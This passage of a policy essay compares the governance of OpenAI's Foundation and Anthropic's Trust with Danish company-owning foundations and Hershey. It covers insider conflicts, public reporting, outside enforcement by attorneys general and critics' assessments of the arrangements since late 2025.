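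American private foundations generally may not do business with their insiders, even at a fair price. The OpenAI Foundation is a public charity, so it faces a looser rule that mainly forbids giving insiders more than fair value. Eldar and Ørberg criticise this part of American law because it restricts private foundations heavily but gives other nonprofits little protection from investors' influence.

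The critical scorecard *OpenAI Report Card* describes several conflicts at OpenAI, partly from evidence in Elon Musk's lawsuit:

- About two months after its agreement with California, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Adam D'Angelo, a board member, owned shares in Cerebras.
- Altman has a stake of about $1.7 billion in the fusion company Helion, which was discussing a power contract with OpenAI.
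- Bret Taylor runs Sierra, an AI company that is one of OpenAI's business partners.

Altman's stakes in companies that deal with OpenAI are worth over $2 billion in total. The scorecard calls this a pattern of self-dealing, but the stakes alone do not prove it. OpenAI needs many chips, and the Cerebras contract may have been fair if people without a stake negotiated and approved it. Still, Altman and Taylor sit on the board that is supposed to protect the public's interest in OpenAI. Ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine Altman's dealings as OpenAI prepares to list its shares.

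Anthropic's ban on financial stakes for its trustees is stricter, though it did not stop Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar from taking a job at the company.

A complete ban on directors' outside investments might exclude too many people who understand AI, since many have invested in the industry or worked in it. A more practical rule would require directors to publish their stakes and take no part in decisions that affect those stakes. This works only if enough directors without a conflict remain to make the decision, which is another reason to appoint outsiders.

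### Public reporting

Danish foundations that own companies must publish annual reports, whose main benefit is to let outsiders see how a foundation uses its money and who runs it. Research like Hansmann and Thomsen's depends on this information. They could calculate 1998 scores for only 84 companies because some foundations had not disclosed enough. There is less evidence that publishing reports makes a board behave better.

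AI developers could easily adopt the same financial reporting. Reporting on safety is harder, because details of a model's dangers or weak safeguards could help attackers. But a safety committee could publish how often it met, which releases it examined, and whether managers made the changes it requested. This would show whether the committee ever used its power, and would reveal little about how the models work.

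OpenAI gave a detailed account of the Hugging Face break-in and later disclosed several other safety incidents, but the public still knows little about what its safety committee does.

The Foundation's charitable plans are also vague. It has pledged $25 billion for health and making society more resilient to AI, but in January 2026 OpenAI would not tell the Chronicle when the Foundation would spend the money. An advisory commission that OpenAI set up in 2025 called for greater transparency and a clearer separation between the charitable mission and the business. The commission disbanded after delivering its report, so it cannot check whether OpenAI follows the advice.

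Anthropic's yearly public benefit report would be more useful if it also listed each time the trustees asked for advance notice, an outside review or a change of plan.

### An outside enforcer

Denmark's Foundation Authority and Pennsylvania's attorney general are the main precedents for outside enforcement. Thomsen says Danish supervisors can demand any information from a foundation and appoint an outside auditor or lawyer to investigate. Hansmann and Thomsen knew of only one recent case serious enough to justify replacing a board, in which someone had set up a foundation to escape creditors. Private citizens generally cannot sue a Danish foundation's directors for mismanagement, so enforcement depends mostly on the authority.

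Danish foundations have done well under this light supervision, but how much the authority contributed is unclear. The failed sale of Hershey is stronger evidence that an enforcer matters, because a court blocked the sale only after the attorney general asked it to.

An official can hold an AI charity to its purpose in the same way, but needs more expertise. Pennsylvania's attorney general could read about the proposed sale of Hershey in a newspaper. An attorney general who wants to know whether OpenAI tested a model properly needs technical staff, or the power to bring in experts, as Danish officials can bring in auditors.

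OpenAI has an enforcer with that job, the California Attorney General. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Rob Bonta said that his office had investigated OpenAI's plans over a year and a half and had won concessions to ensure that charitable assets served their purpose and that OpenAI would prioritise safety. His office's investigation of the Hugging Face incident is an early test of whether it will enforce those concessions.

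No public official is responsible for enforcing Anthropic's Trust, because the Trust is not a charity. As Anthropic first designed it, the company and groups of long-standing shareholders could go to court to enforce the trust agreement. Anthropic could also give that right to a university or a nonprofit with no stake in the company. It could let an outside institution choose some trustees, too. For example, the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences appoints the entire board of the Carlsberg Foundation.

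Both developers face other public scrutiny, including the Federal Trade Commission's demands for safety documents. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of attorneys general is investigating OpenAI over user safety, data practices and child protection. Such inquiries can expose misconduct, but they enforce laws that apply to any company and do not give anyone the power to make Anthropic keep to its mission.

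### How the arrangements have performed since October 2025

Most published assessments of the new arrangements come from critics. In May 2026, campaigners told Bonta that OpenAI's board lacked sufficient safeguards for independent oversight. Their *OpenAI Report Card* concluded in October that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent".

Their evidence on this point is good. OpenAI appointed Christiano, the extra outside director that California required, only about six weeks before the deadline. In July it had appointed two bank executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. OpenAI chose this overlap, since it could have put them on only one board.

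The scorecard is less fair on safety. It says OpenAI has removed safety from its mission statement and dissolved four safety teams since the restructuring. But two of those teams closed in 2024, well before the restructuring, and OpenAI says the most recent one, its preparedness team, still exists. The change to the mission statement also matters less than the company's charter, under which directors must still consider only the mission on safety questions.

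OpenAI can point to its pauses in training and to its request that California strengthen SB 53, the state's AI safety law, with shutdown controls and independent audits. The scorecard correctly criticizes OpenAI's own reforms for remaining voluntary, but asking for a law is better evidence of commitment than another promise, because OpenAI could not drop the law when it became inconvenient. However, the request puts OpenAI at little competitive disadvantage, since the law would bind competitors too.

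Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, assessed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in a November 2026 report for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that often criticises the industry. Lévesque finds that all three resolve conflicts in favour of financial interests, even though OpenAI and Anthropic have mission bodies and DeepMind belongs to an ordinary for-profit company. If mission bodies made a large difference, OpenAI and Anthropic should behave differently from DeepMind.

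This is a serious criticism, but the three companies may behave alike because they compete with one another, and we cannot tell from comparing them what OpenAI would have done without its Foundation. Some decisions do not fit the pattern. Anthropic gave up Pentagon work to keep two limits on the use of Claude, and OpenAI accepted a competitive disadvantage when it paused training. However, there is no public evidence that the Trust or the Foundation was responsible for either decision.

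In *Coming Soon*, AI Now's summary of the report, Lévesque (2026) says stock market listings will probably make companies even less willing to put the mission first. But Lévesque also thinks listings give campaigners two new ways to hold companies to their promises, through securities law and shareholder activism.

Securities law lets regulators and investors sue a listed company if it misleads shareholders about something important. Anthropic could face such a suit if it falsely said that its trustees had approved the outside reviewers of a risk report. These suits work best for specific promises, so they also give a company's lawyers a reason to keep its promises vague.

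Shareholder activists cannot outvote Anthropic's founders, but they can ask for information. At Hershey, a shareholder resolution asked the company to publish votes by share class, which would show what ordinary investors want when the trust outvotes them. The same disclosure at Anthropic would show whether public shareholders wanted more caution or less. The results may disappoint the activists, since many of those shareholders presumably bought the stock to make money.
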